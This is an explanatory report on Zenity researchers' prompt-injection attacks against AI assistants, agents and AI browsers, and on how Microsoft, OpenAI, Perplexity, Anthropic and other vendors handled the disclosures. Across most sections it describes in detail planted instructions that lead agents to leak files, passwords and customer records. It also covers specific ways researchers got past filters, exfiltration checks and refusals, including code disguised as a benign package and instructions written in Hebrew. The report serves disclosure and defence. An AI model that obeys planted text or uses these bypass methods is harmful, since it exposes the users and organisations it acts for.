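# Michael Bargury's vulnerability disclosures to AI vendors, and how the vendors responded

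## Michael Bargury and how flaws in AI products are reported

Michael Bargury is a security researcher. Since 2024, he and colleagues at the company Zenity have told Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Salesforce and other vendors about ways to hijack AI assistants and agents. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending mail or changing records, as well as answering questions. Vendors can block an attack once they have seen it, but Bargury says the weakness behind it remains and an attacker who rewords the attack will get through again.

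SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* covers both sides of that disagreement. Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a Zenity researcher, used only emails to get a customer-service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to send him account records. Bargury said Microsoft took the report seriously, changed the product so that Sharbat's prompts stopped working, and paid a bounty. He still did not think Microsoft had solved the problem, because an attacker can reword the instructions.

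### Bargury and Zenity

Bargury used to work for Microsoft, one of the companies to which he now reports vulnerabilities. He was a senior architect in its Cloud Security CTO Office, where, according to his author page at Dark Reading, a security news site, he founded and headed security product work on connected devices, programming interfaces and confidential computing. He then co-founded Zenity and became its chief technology officer. He speaks regularly at Black Hat and DEF CON, security conferences held each August in Las Vegas. According to the biography printed with his *PleaseFix* (2026), a conference talk on AI agents in web browsers, he co-leads two projects at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. One is a scheme for scoring vulnerabilities in AI systems. He also contributes to ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI that the research organisation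 MITRE maintains.

Bargury shares credit for the findings with Sharbat and Stav Cohen. Marina Simakov wrote up an attack on the coding tool Cursor, and Bargury named six colleagues in his 2024 Black Hat slides.

Zenity has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells software that monitors a customer's AI agents and can block or alter their actions, so it gains when companies conclude that the vendors cannot secure agents themselves. According to *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026), Zenity had 230 employees at the time of that round, in August 2026. Microsoft has also invested in Zenity. Its venture fund, M12, led an investment that Zenity (2024) announced on 30 July 2024 along with plans for a joint go-to-market strategy, and Bargury demonstrated attacks on Microsoft Copilot at Black Hat the following week. Zenity's sales motive does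 not make a recorded demonstration false, but it matters more for the vendors' replies, because they are sent privately and Zenity is often the only party to publish them.

### Indirect prompt injection

Most of the attacks use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. This works because a language model receives its vendor's instructions, the user's question and any documents it has fetched as a single sequence of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates commands from material to read. Microsoft (2025) similarly describes the risk as crafted data that the model "misinterprets as instructions".

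Suppose Anna asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is a gardening club's newsletter, and its last line, in white text on a white background, is a request for any AI reading it to end by recommending tulips. Anna cannot see the line, but the assistant processes it along with everything else. It summarises a dentist's reminder and two invoices, then recommends tulips. The club influenced the summary without having her password or accessing her account.

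*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of a document about meeting policies in which Bargury hid a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT in white, size-one type. Whether a hidden prompt is harmless or leads to theft depends on what the assistant can access and what it can do.

In the slides for his 2024 Black Hat talk, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, Bargury lists three requirements for such an attack: a way in, control of the instructions (which he calls a jailbreak), and a way out or a way to cause an effect. He argues that together these come close to remote code execution, which means running one's own program on someone else's machine.

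The slides list three ways in for an attack: what the user types, web search results, and the company's own store of mail, chats and files. Outsiders can add to that store, because anyone can email an employee and Microsoft Teams accepts messages from people in other organisations. According to the slides, Copilot did not distinguish external messages from internal ones. An attacker can gain control if they guess roughly what the user will ask, such as "summarize my email", so that Copilot fetches the planted message and adds it to the model's prompt. The attack can then act through Copilot's answer, which can show a false bank account number or a link to a phishing page, or through a web search or connected tool that carries data to the attacker. In Anna's case, it acted only through the summary.

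A vendor can act at any of the three points:

- At the way in, it can filter. Microsoft (2026) told administrators in July that its email security product would now detect messages containing prompt injections and quarantine those it was most confident about.
- Over control, it can try to make the model ignore planted commands. Microsoft uses hardened system prompts, meaning standing instructions to the model, and a technique named Spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart from the rest.
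- At the way out, it can remove the exit. An image address can carry stolen data, which reaches the attacker's server when the user's screen loads the picture. Bargury's July 2025 essay for Zenity Labs, *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, noted that Microsoft Copilot did not display such images and that ChatGPT first checked whether the address had been generated on the fly.

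The image rules are hard boundaries, meaning that ordinary software enforces them regardless of the model's output. Spotlighting and system prompts work only when the model follows them.

Another team's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot had to get past several of these defences at once. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a flaw that the research group Aim Labs found and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker sent an email, whose text had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect injected prompts before it could control Copilot. To get data out, Aim Labs combined a style of link that Copilot's filter failed to remove, an image that loaded automatically, and a Microsoft Teams address that was on Copilot's list of permitted addresses. Fixing the link filter or the list would have stopped that attack, but the model would have remained just as likely to treat an email as a command.

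Bargury and Microsoft may disagree less on this last point than it seems. Microsoft's guide for developers, *Defend indirect prompt injection*, recommends assuming that such attacks are inevitable and designing systems to contain them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026. Bargury and Microsoft disagree about what a vendor may claim after it has stopped one attack.

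### From private report to publication

Researchers who find such an attack normally follow coordinated disclosure, reporting the flaw to the vendor privately and delaying publication so that the vendor can fix it. Many people still call this "responsible disclosure", a name that Microsoft dropped as too subjective. Microsoft's fairly detailed published rules illustrate the stages of the process well.

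Reports about Microsoft products go to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks for a description of the attack and the ID of the conversation in which it happened. MSRC acknowledges the report and opens a case, and engineers try to reproduce the attack, which must work on the latest version of the product. Reproducing an attack is harder with AI than with most software because a model may follow a planted instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next, and the vendor may have changed the model or a filter since the researcher recorded the attack.

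Vendors sometimes decline coordinated disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrated attacks on web browsers with built-in AI agents but did not name the products because their vendors had declined it.

If the vendor can reproduce the attack, it rates the severity. Under Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, a prompt injection is critical when it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions for that user, with no user interaction. Such attacks are usually called zero-click. Zenity spells the term "0click" and applies it to attacks that need nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. An attack could therefore meet Zenity's definition but not Microsoft's. Anna, for example, asked for a summary, which a strict reader could count as interaction.

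The vendor then fixes the flaw or declines to, and decides separately whether to pay. A bug bounty is a payment for a report that meets the vendor's published rules. Microsoft's bounties for Copilot range from $100 to $30,000, though the company may pay more at its discretion. The highest awards go to critical flaws of older kinds, such as code injection. Microsoft classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation", and in that category it pays $8,000 for a complete report of a critical flaw, $800 for an incomplete report, and nothing for a low-severity flaw. A report that also fits a better-paid category receives the higher sum. These rates cover the consumer versions of Copilot. The list of eligible products does not include Copilot Studio or Microsoft 365 Copilot, two workplace products that Zenity has attacked. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure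 while building community* (2025) explains that researchers who miss a bounty can still earn a place on a public leaderboard.

The vendor may also assign a CVE, a public identifier for a recognised vulnerability. Publication comes last. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* asks researchers to withhold details until the company has had a chance to diagnose the flaw and offer a tested fix, but allows earlier joint warnings if attackers are already using it. The policy sets no deadline, but researchers often set their own, commonly 90 days. Bargury doubts that private reporting suits prompt injection, and in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) he argued for sharing such attacks openly, as defenders share malware samples.

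Vendors decide separately whether to fix a flaw, pay a bounty and assign a CVE. A vendor can pay for a report without assigning a CVE, or fix a flaw without paying a bounty, so one of these steps doesn't prove the vendor took another.

### What a vendor can decide

A report can end in at least six ways, and press accounts often fold several of them into "fixed" or "rejected".

| Outcome | What the vendor does | What an attacker can still do |
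|---|---|---|
| Root cause removed | Takes away the ability or error the attack depended on | Look for a different flaw |
| One route blocked | Stops the reported prompt, link or file | Reword the prompt or take another route |
| Risk reduced | Adds a filter, a confirmation step or an administrator's switch | Try repeatedly, or trick the user into confirming |
| Won't fix | Closes the report without changing the product | Repeat the attack as reported |
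| Intended behaviour | Replies that the product worked as designed | Repeat the attack as reported |
| Outside the programme's scope | Declines a bounty, and may or may not change the product | Depends on whether the vendor acts anyway |

In practice, the choice between the first two rows depends on what one takes the bug to be. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, complains that staff who sort incoming reports treat everything with "prompt injection" in the title as a duplicate, when the reports concern "very different bugs with different fixes". He wants researchers to name the specific fault, such as the leak of data through image addresses. A vendor that stops displaying images has removed the root cause if the bug is that leak, but has blocked only one route if the bug is that the model obeys strangers' text. Vendor and researcher can therefore both describe the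 change accurately and still disagree about whether the bug is "fixed".

A single response can also combine a repair with a mitigation. After Zenity reported attacks on Perplexity's AI browser, Perplexity addressed the underlying fault and introduced stricter confirmations for sensitive actions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The repair applies to that particular fault, while the confirmations only make attacks less likely to succeed.

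The phrase "by design" causes a different confusion because both sides use it. Vendors use it to close a report, meaning the product worked as intended, while Bargury uses it as an accusation. His *PleaseFix* abstract lists powers that vendors have given to browser agents and concludes, "These are design choices, not vulnerabilities."

A scope decision determines whether a report can earn a bounty, and is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaw is. Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker, attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions, and attempts to extract the system prompt. It also excludes any category of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". That clause could be read to cover all prompt injection. Microsoft evidently reads it more narrowly, since it still advertises awards for inference manipulation, but it reserves the right to reject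 a submission at its sole discretion.

A closed ticket does not show what the outcome was. *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), Bargury's list of attacks and their status, applies the label "ticket closed" both to a vendor that called the problem a known issue and advised users to be careful, and to one that said its engineers were working on a fix.

### Checking a fix from outside

When software runs on a customer's own machine, researchers can compare a fix with the previous version and judge whether the change is wide enough. AI assistants run mostly on the vendor's servers. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud Service Security Update* (2022) presents this as an advantage, and it is one for safety, because a repair reaches every user at once and customers usually have nothing to install. Microsoft also says its engineers look for chances to eliminate whole classes of flaw rather than single ones. Without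 a copy of either version, an outsider cannot tell which of these a fix did.

For years, cloud companies did not disclose flaws they had repaired unless customers needed to act, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. In that June 2024 post, Microsoft committed to issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers need do nothing. It still issues them. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-41105* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft record for a flaw in its Azure cloud, tagged as affecting a service that only the vendor hosts. Because the commitment covers only critical flaws, the rating MSRC gives a report can determine whether Microsoft tells the public about the flaw at all. Under the CVE programme's rules, vendors "should" disclose flaws that could cause significant harm, but they are not obliged to. A CVE confirms that a flaw existed but does not necessarily explain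 how the vendor repaired it.

The researcher can then only rerun the old attack or try variants of it. If the old attack still works, the vendor has not fixed the flaw. If it fails, the vendor may have redesigned the product, blocked one route for sending data out, retrained the model or added the attack's wording to a filter, or the model may not have followed the instruction that time. Trying many variants can narrow down these explanations but not settle which is right. Bargury's 2025 list marks the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio attacks as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)". The words in brackets are about as much as anyone outside OpenAI or Microsoft could confirm by testing. They also suit Zenity's argument, but they do not establish that either company only blocked a prompt.

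## Reports that vendors fixed, and what each fix closed

After Zenity reported attacks on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Perplexity's Comet browser and two features of OpenAI's ChatGPT, the vendors stopped the attacks it had demonstrated. The fixes differ in how much they left open to later attacks because the vendors changed different things.

### Copilot Studio: filtering the prompt

Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. One of Microsoft's showcase examples was the consultancy McKinsey's customer-service agent, which read incoming email, looked up the customer and forwarded the request to the right employee. In its *AgentFlayer* post on Copilot Studio, Zenity Labs describes building a simplified replica of that agent and attacking the replica.

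The replica agent acted on any email that reached its inbox. The researchers first got it to email them the names of its files and tools. They then told it to reply with the contents of one file, and it returned the whole file, which had about ten rows. The researchers put the limit at around 100 rows per email. Another message made the agent query a connected Salesforce customer database and send back dozens of records, as many as fit in one email. No employee had to open or approve anything, so the attack was zero-click even by a strict definition.

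Zenity reported the attack on 21 February 2025. MSRC opened a case a week later, reproduced the behaviour by 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April, 62 days after the report. Zenity reran the attack the next day and confirmed that it failed. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid $8,000.

Microsoft did not tell Zenity how the fix worked. Zenity Labs inferred from its tests that Microsoft had mainly used a classifier to filter out injected instructions before they reached the agent. The researchers believed that Microsoft had blacklisted their particular message, but they could not confirm that by testing from outside.

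The post repeats Bargury's warning that a reworded message could get past the new filter. The warning is plausible because the EchoLeak attack got past a Microsoft classifier in another product, but the post does not demonstrate this against the new filter.

If Zenity's inference is right, the agent could still receive email from anyone, read customer records and email strangers. Zenity advises companies to list the addresses allowed to trigger an agent, which suits an internal agent better than one that answers the public. A company could also restrict the agent to the records of the customer who wrote in, which would limit the loss whatever the email contained.

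### ChatGPT Connectors: closing an exit

Connectors link ChatGPT to a user's accounts on services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on ChatGPT describes an attack in which the user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document instructs ChatGPT to search the user's Google Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and to send them out in the address of an image.

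OpenAI had anticipated this, so ChatGPT sent an image's address to a checking service and loaded the image only if the service judged the address safe. The service rejected the researchers' first choice of server, so they moved the image to Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, a host the service accepted. Willison points out in *The Summer of Johann* that anyone can create storage space on that host and turn on its request logs. The logs recorded the full image address, including the keys.

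Zenity was not the first to get past this check. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported the underlying image leak in early 2023, and OpenAI added the check in December 2023. In his August 2025 post *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger used the same Azure host and complained that OpenAI had still not fixed some bypasses he had reported in October 2024. The security company Tenable bypassed the check through a different trusted site, whose links forwarded visitors to pages Tenable controlled.

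Bargury told WIRED in August 2025 that OpenAI had quickly blocked Zenity's technique. OpenAI did not immediately comment. Based on Rehberger's post, OpenAI may have blocked Zenity's prompt first and kept trusting the Azure host for a while, but neither researcher dated his tests closely enough to show whether this happened.

OpenAI later published its own explanation, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which does not mention Zenity. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that a list of trusted sites is not enough, partly because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere. A very strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Under OpenAI's new rule, ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An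 address with a stolen key attached is new, so it fails this test on any host. ChatGPT must then try another site or show the user a warning.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the stronger check to around August 2025 and says it stopped the attacks that Rehberger had published that month. One of those attacks used the Azure host, so this is good evidence from outside Zenity that OpenAI eventually closed the exfiltration route. Bargury gives OpenAI less credit in his list of attacks, where he says only that the injection stopped working.

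An attacker who already has many public pages could still leak small amounts of data by assigning a letter to each page and having ChatGPT load them in an order that spells out a secret. Rehberger described this trick in 2023 and notes that OpenAI acknowledges it. It is slow and unreliable, because browsers store pages they have already loaded and requests can arrive out of order. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers will not know about the check and will leave it out of their products, as happened earlier with the Mac and iPhone apps. According to OpenAI, the check now covers page visits in its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool as well as ordinary chats.

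The new rule does not stop ChatGPT from following instructions planted in a document, so it could still give the user a false summary, for instance. The same limit applies to Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI released in June 2026 to restrict outgoing requests further. OpenAI warns on its help page, quoted in Willison (2026), that an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response".

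### Perplexity Comet: adding a hard boundary

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Like other browsers, it can also display files stored on the user's computer. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on local files shows how an outsider could use a calendar invitation to exploit this ability.

The invitation began with ordinary meeting details, followed by a long blank space and then instructions that few people would scroll down to see. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent read those instructions and went to the attacker's web page. Instructions there led it to search the computer's folders, open a file of passwords and load a web address containing the file's contents. The researchers used dummy passwords and had revised the invitation on their own test accounts until it worked reliably with many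 different requests. A real attacker could test an invitation in the same way and then need only one attempt on the victim.

Zenity reported the attack on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. On 23 January 2026, 93 days after the report, Perplexity added a hard boundary that stopped the agent from opening local file addresses, although users could still open them.

Four days later, Zenity told Perplexity that the agent could still reach the files if the attacker wrote the address in a different form. Zenity then extended its planned publication date from 90 to 120 days after its report. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed on 13 February that it worked.

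The post, published in March, says the agent can no longer reach local files "no matter the prompt or the situation". That was too confident, because *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity's page on the wider set of browser attacks it presented in August 2026, reports a second bypass that involved adding something to the end of the address. The March post does not mention this bypass, so the researchers probably found it after the February retest. Zenity says it reported the additional bypasses to Perplexity, but has not said whether Perplexity closed the second one.

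Zenity has also described the same fix in two ways. In its March press release, Zenity (2026) stated that Perplexity had "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before publication. On the later page, Zenity complains that each fix "missed the behavior underneath". The statements are compatible only if the first refers to the agent's access to files and the second to its tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. Bargury had already made the second point in the March press release, where he called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" rather than a bug.

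Both bypasses worked by writing a file address in a different form. Failing to block such variants is a mistake web developers have made for decades, and a rule that denied the agent every local file, however the address was written, would have stopped both. The bypasses therefore suggest that Perplexity drew its boundary too narrowly more than they suggest that hard boundaries cannot work. But they mattered only because the agent still followed the attacker's instructions and would try any address it received.

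### Comet and 1Password: optional protections

On 3 November 2025, Zenity reported a related attack to Perplexity and 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity that September. Users could install 1Password's browser extension in Comet. In the configuration Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website.

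In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post on 1Password, another calendar invitation leads Comet to the 1Password website, where Comet reveals a stored password and sends it to the attacker. In a longer version of the attack, Comet changes the 1Password account's own password and copies the Secret Key, a code needed to sign in on a new device. With both, the attacker could take over the account. A second sign-in factor would have prevented the takeover, but Comet could still have leaked individual passwords.

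1Password concluded on 24 November that its own product had no vulnerability, and it published an advisory on 30 January. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and say that the attack bypasses none of the company's security controls. They accept that an AI assistant could view items and change settings in an unlocked account, as the user could. Zenity said in its press release that 1Password had traced the root cause to Perplexity's browser, Comet, but Hall and Sen discuss AI browsers in general and do not name Comet.

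1Password nevertheless added a setting that turns off automatic sign-in. Users can also have the extension prompt them before it fills in a login. 1Password thanked Zenity's Stav Cohen and the research team in its advisory. On 13 February, Perplexity improved its detection of this kind of injection, made confirmations stricter and added a setting that blocks the agent from chosen websites.

Zenity Labs considers the website setting the strongest of Perplexity's measures, because it would have stopped the whole attack regardless of the prompt. But users had to list the sites themselves, and 1Password left automatic sign-in on by default, so a user who changed no settings relied on Perplexity's detection and on noticing a suspicious request for confirmation. Zenity shares OpenAI's concern that people who see too many of these requests approve them without reading them.

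### ChatGPT Workspace Agents: removing a feature

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let employees create agents by describing them in ordinary language. An agent can use the employee's connected services, such as Outlook and Slack, and run on a schedule. Zenity found that an attacker could use a single link to create an agent inside a victim's company, and named the attack AgentForger.

Zenity Labs explains that a link to the agent builder could include a first instruction, which the builder submitted automatically when someone opened the link. The researchers' instruction had the builder connect every service the victim had already authorised, turn off approval requests and publish the agent. The new agent then checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for orders from the attacker, and would keep running after the victim closed the page.

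For the attack to work, the victim had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, have connected at least one service and click the link. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* lists the same conditions. Zenity says there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw outside its research.

AgentForger closely resembles cross-site request forgery, a well-known flaw in ordinary websites. For example, a bank's website might transfer money whenever a logged-in customer opens a web address containing the amount and the recipient. An attacker can fill in those details and email the link to a customer. If the customer clicks it, the bank sends the money, because the request comes from the customer's own browser with a valid login. Developers prevent this by requiring proof that the request began on the bank's own page, or by asking the customer to confirm it.

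OpenAI's builder similarly accepted an attacker's text as the user's own request. The Copilot Studio and Comet attacks worked only if the model treated an attacker's message as a command, but here the website itself put the attacker's text where the user's instructions belonged. Even a model that perfectly separated users' commands from other people's text would have received the attacker's text as a user's command.

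Zenity reported the AgentForger flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instruction, according to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). This fix did not require making the model better at recognising attacks, and OpenAI gave up little because users could still open the builder and type a request. In the press release, Bargury called AgentForger "an agent trust failure", but the release also traces it to "a single overpermissive parameter", which is a much more ordinary fault.

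The second cause Zenity identified was that the builder let the same written instruction change security settings, including the one that requires a person's approval. Zenity does not say whether OpenAI changed this. If OpenAI did not, an attacker who found another way to put text into the builder could again ask it to turn approvals off.

### How the fixes compare

| Product | Time from report to fix | Main change | What an attacker might still do |
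|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | 62 days | A prompt filter, by Zenity's inference | Reword the email |
| ChatGPT Connectors | "Quickly", according to Bargury | Automatic loading only for addresses already public | Distort an answer, or leak data slowly |
| Comet, local files | 93 days, and 112 for the second fix | A block on the agent opening local files | Use the second bypass, if it remains open |
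| Comet with 1Password | 88 days for 1Password, 102 for Perplexity | Optional settings, better detection and more confirmations | Target users who kept the default settings |
| Workspace Agents | 4 days | Removal of the instruction from the link | Look for another way into the builder |

Rewording the prompt helps an attacker much more against a filter than against the other kinds of fix. A filter has to recognise a malicious request in any language or disguise, and attackers can keep trying new wordings until one gets through. But a vendor can add a filter without removing any of the product's features. For example, a customer-service agent can still read emails from strangers, which is the job its owner built it for.

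OpenAI's address check and Perplexity's file block do not depend on how persuasive the prompt is. An attacker has to find a gap in the rule, as Zenity did with Comet, and the vendor can close that gap with ordinary code. But each rule blocks only one route. Blocking local files did not protect the passwords in 1Password, and checking image addresses would not have stopped the Copilot Studio agent, which sent the records by email.

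Removing the feature an attack relies on is the most thorough fix, but a vendor can do that only when customers don't much need the feature. OpenAI could drop an instruction from a link, but Microsoft could not stop a customer-service agent from reading email without making it useless, nor could Perplexity stop Comet's agent from reading web pages.

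## Reports that vendors narrowed, disputed or declined to fix

Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity all made changes after the reports described above. Other reports led to disputes over whether the vendor needed to change anything or had already done so. Vendors' answers to these reports include four that are easy to confuse: the attacker must already be inside, the behaviour is intended, the report is outside the programme's rules, and the flaw is already fixed. The first answer is wrong if the attack also works from outside. A vendor who gives the last answer accepts that there was a fault, so any dispute is about when the fix arrived and how much it covers.

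### Microsoft 365 Copilot: an attacker already inside

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, chats and files. *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Bargury demonstrated five ways to abuse it at Black Hat in August 2024. Several required the attacker to control an employee's email account first.

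According to Bargury's Black Hat slides, he could use a hijacked account to ask Copilot for the owner's name, job and manager, which an intruder would otherwise have to piece together from old emails. He could also get Copilot to repeat confidential material without its confidentiality label, which companies rely on to stop documents from leaking. Lazzaro describes Copilot relaying information that the user had no permission to view, but the slides support the narrower claim that Bargury got around the controls on labelled documents.

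His third success was automated spear-phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. Copilot can imitate the account owner's writing style, so an intruder could quickly send convincing emails to the owner's colleagues. Bargury released a tool for this, LOLCopilot, in a public code repository, where both companies testing their defences and intruders could get it.

At this point in the talk, Bargury said he had not found a way in from outside or a way to send data out. Microsoft had limited Copilot's internet access to Bing searches and stopped it from displaying web links and images.

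Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, thanked Bargury and told WIRED that the risk was similar to that of other "post-compromise" techniques, which an intruder uses after breaking in. That fairly describes the first three techniques, because an intruder with an employee's account could already search the mailbox and write to colleagues, and Copilot only made this faster.

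But Bargury had anticipated the answer in his slides, where a chief executive accepts the risk because "it's only internal after all" and Bargury replies, "Challenge accepted." He then presented two attacks that began with a message from outside.

In one attack, the attacker emails an employee false bank details for a supplier. When the employee asks Copilot for the supplier's details, Copilot finds the email and gives the attacker's account number. The email also contains instructions on which source Copilot should cite, so checking the citation may not reveal the fraud. In the other attack, an employee asks how to reach an administration website and Copilot gives a link to a phishing page. Lazzaro confirms that neither attack needed a compromised account.

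The slides therefore show three techniques that follow a break-in and two that come before one. The two outside attacks still depended on the employee sending the money or following the link, but "post-compromise" is the wrong description for them because a phishing page is a common way to steal an account in the first place. Misner may have meant only the attacks that used a hijacked account, though he did not make that distinction in his published remark.

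Misner also said that Microsoft was working with Bargury on the findings. Microsoft does not appear to have said which changes resulted. The email filter it announced almost two years later, in July 2026, acts on the route both outside attacks used, but Microsoft did not link it to Bargury's talk.

In August 2025, Zenity Labs said it had hijacked Microsoft 365 Copilot again, through Teams messages and invisible instructions in shared documents, and had extracted past chats. If so, Zenity had found a way to get data out of Copilot, which Bargury lacked halfway through his 2024 talk. Zenity's summary does not explain how the attack worked or give Microsoft's reply, so it is weak evidence about whether Microsoft had stopped the original attacks.

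### Gemini, Salesforce and Cursor: "won't fix" or already fixed

Zenity's AgentFlayer research, presented in August 2025, included the attacks on Copilot Studio and ChatGPT Connectors, whose vendors had fixed the flaws. It also covered three products whose vendors, Zenity said, had decided not to fix the problem. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reported Zenity's claim and later added replies from two of the vendors.

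| Product | What Zenity demonstrated | Response, according to Zenity | Response, according to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | A user asks for a customer's bank account and gets the attacker's | Won't fix | New layered defences "fix this type of issue" |
| Salesforce Einstein | A planted customer-service case makes the agent change the email addresses on all cases | Won't fix | Fixed "the specific issue" on 11 July 2025 |
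| Cursor | A planted work ticket makes the coding agent collect credentials and send them out | Won't fix | SecurityWeek carried no reply |

The Salesforce attack worked against companies that let Einstein process new cases automatically. By changing the addresses, an attacker could route a company's correspondence with its customers through their own server. Salesforce said it had tested its fix and that nobody could exploit the flaw any longer.

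Salesforce's date is 26 days before Bargury and Sharbat gave Zenity's presentation. If the date is right, Zenity's "won't fix" was out of date when they spoke. Salesforce may have closed Zenity's report before it finished the repair. In his list, Bargury uses "ticket closed" even where a fix was still under way, so Zenity may have mistaken a closed ticket for a refusal. Salesforce did not explain what it had changed, and by "the specific issue" it may have meant only the route that Zenity demonstrated.

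Google made a broader claim with less detail. It gave no date beyond "recently" and did not say whether it had tested Zenity's attack against the new defences or whether any of the layers was a hard boundary. Google also told SecurityWeek that real attackers rarely used prompt injection and that most of the work on it was academic. Those points are a reason to treat the problem as less urgent, but they do not show whether Google had fixed it.

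Zenity overstated its case too. Its press release advertised attacks that work "without requiring any user action" (Zenity Labs, 2025), but the Gemini demonstration, which meets Zenity's definition of zero-click, needed a user to ask for bank details.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the attack applied when a developer connected it to Jira, a system for tracking work. Some companies automatically turn incoming emails into Jira tickets, and Zenity found hundreds of such systems. An outsider could email one of them and wait for a developer's agent to read the ticket. Google and Salesforce both reported fixes, so Cursor may well be the vendor on Bargury's list that called its problem a known issue. Of the three responses, only leaving a known issue to users would clearly fit "won't fix".

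### Claude in Chrome: a report outside the rules

At Black Hat in August 2026, Bargury and Cohen presented PleaseFix, a family of attacks on AI agents in five browsers or browser extensions: Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. They had already published the attacks on Comet that used calendar invitations. In *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, Antipov (2026) puts the total at about twenty problems.

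Claude in Chrome lets Anthropic's model read and operate web pages. Zenity Labs' report *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which a user asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which contains hidden instructions. Claude follows them and runs the attacker's code on pages where the user is logged in. The model refused code that looked malicious, so the researchers disguised theirs as a harmless software package. They copied the user's Gmail and gave themselves access to the user's entire Google Drive. They also took over Slack, X and Claude accounts by intercepting the codes and login links those services emailed.

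Claude's "ask before acting" mode did not prevent this. Claude could run code without asking the user to approve the specific website, and the hidden instructions made it add Google Drive to the plan it showed the user. The user still had to approve that plan, but Zenity describes all its browser attacks as needing "zero human intervention".

On 27 December 2025, Zenity reported that an email could be used to run code on any website. It sent the report through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for vendors. Zenity reported the account takeovers on 12 January 2026, and HackerOne closed this second report the next day as a duplicate of the first, which was still open. On 27 January, Anthropic's programme closed the first report as "Informative", a HackerOne label for useful reports that do not call for an immediate fix. The same day, Anthropic told Zenity that the second report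 was ineligible for its Vulnerability Disclosure Program.

Both attacks relied on Claude's ability to run code, so one fix might have stopped both. If so, it was reasonable to call the second report a duplicate. Marking a report as a duplicate normally does no harm, because the vendor can fix the flaw under the original report. But by Zenity's account, the original report ended without a fix, and Zenity said in August that the risks "persist to this day".

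SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the findings "were classified as 'informative'" but omits the decision on eligibility. Neither decision amounts to Anthropic saying that Claude behaved as intended. Zenity does not give Anthropic's reasons, and it is the only source for the dates and labels.

### ChatGPT Atlas: a risk acknowledged without a specific fix

Bargury considered Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the best defended of the five. OpenAI had released an update with a model trained to resist attacks and with stronger safeguards around that model. Nolan (2025) reported in December that OpenAI thought some kinds of attack on AI browsers were likely to remain.

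On 11 January 2026, Zenity reported two attacks on OpenAI's Atlas browser. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* explains that both start with a comment under a post on X. When a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment leads it to the attacker's page. In the first attack, instructions on that page make Atlas send phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. The researchers got past several OpenAI filters meant to prevent this, partly by writing the instructions in Hebrew.

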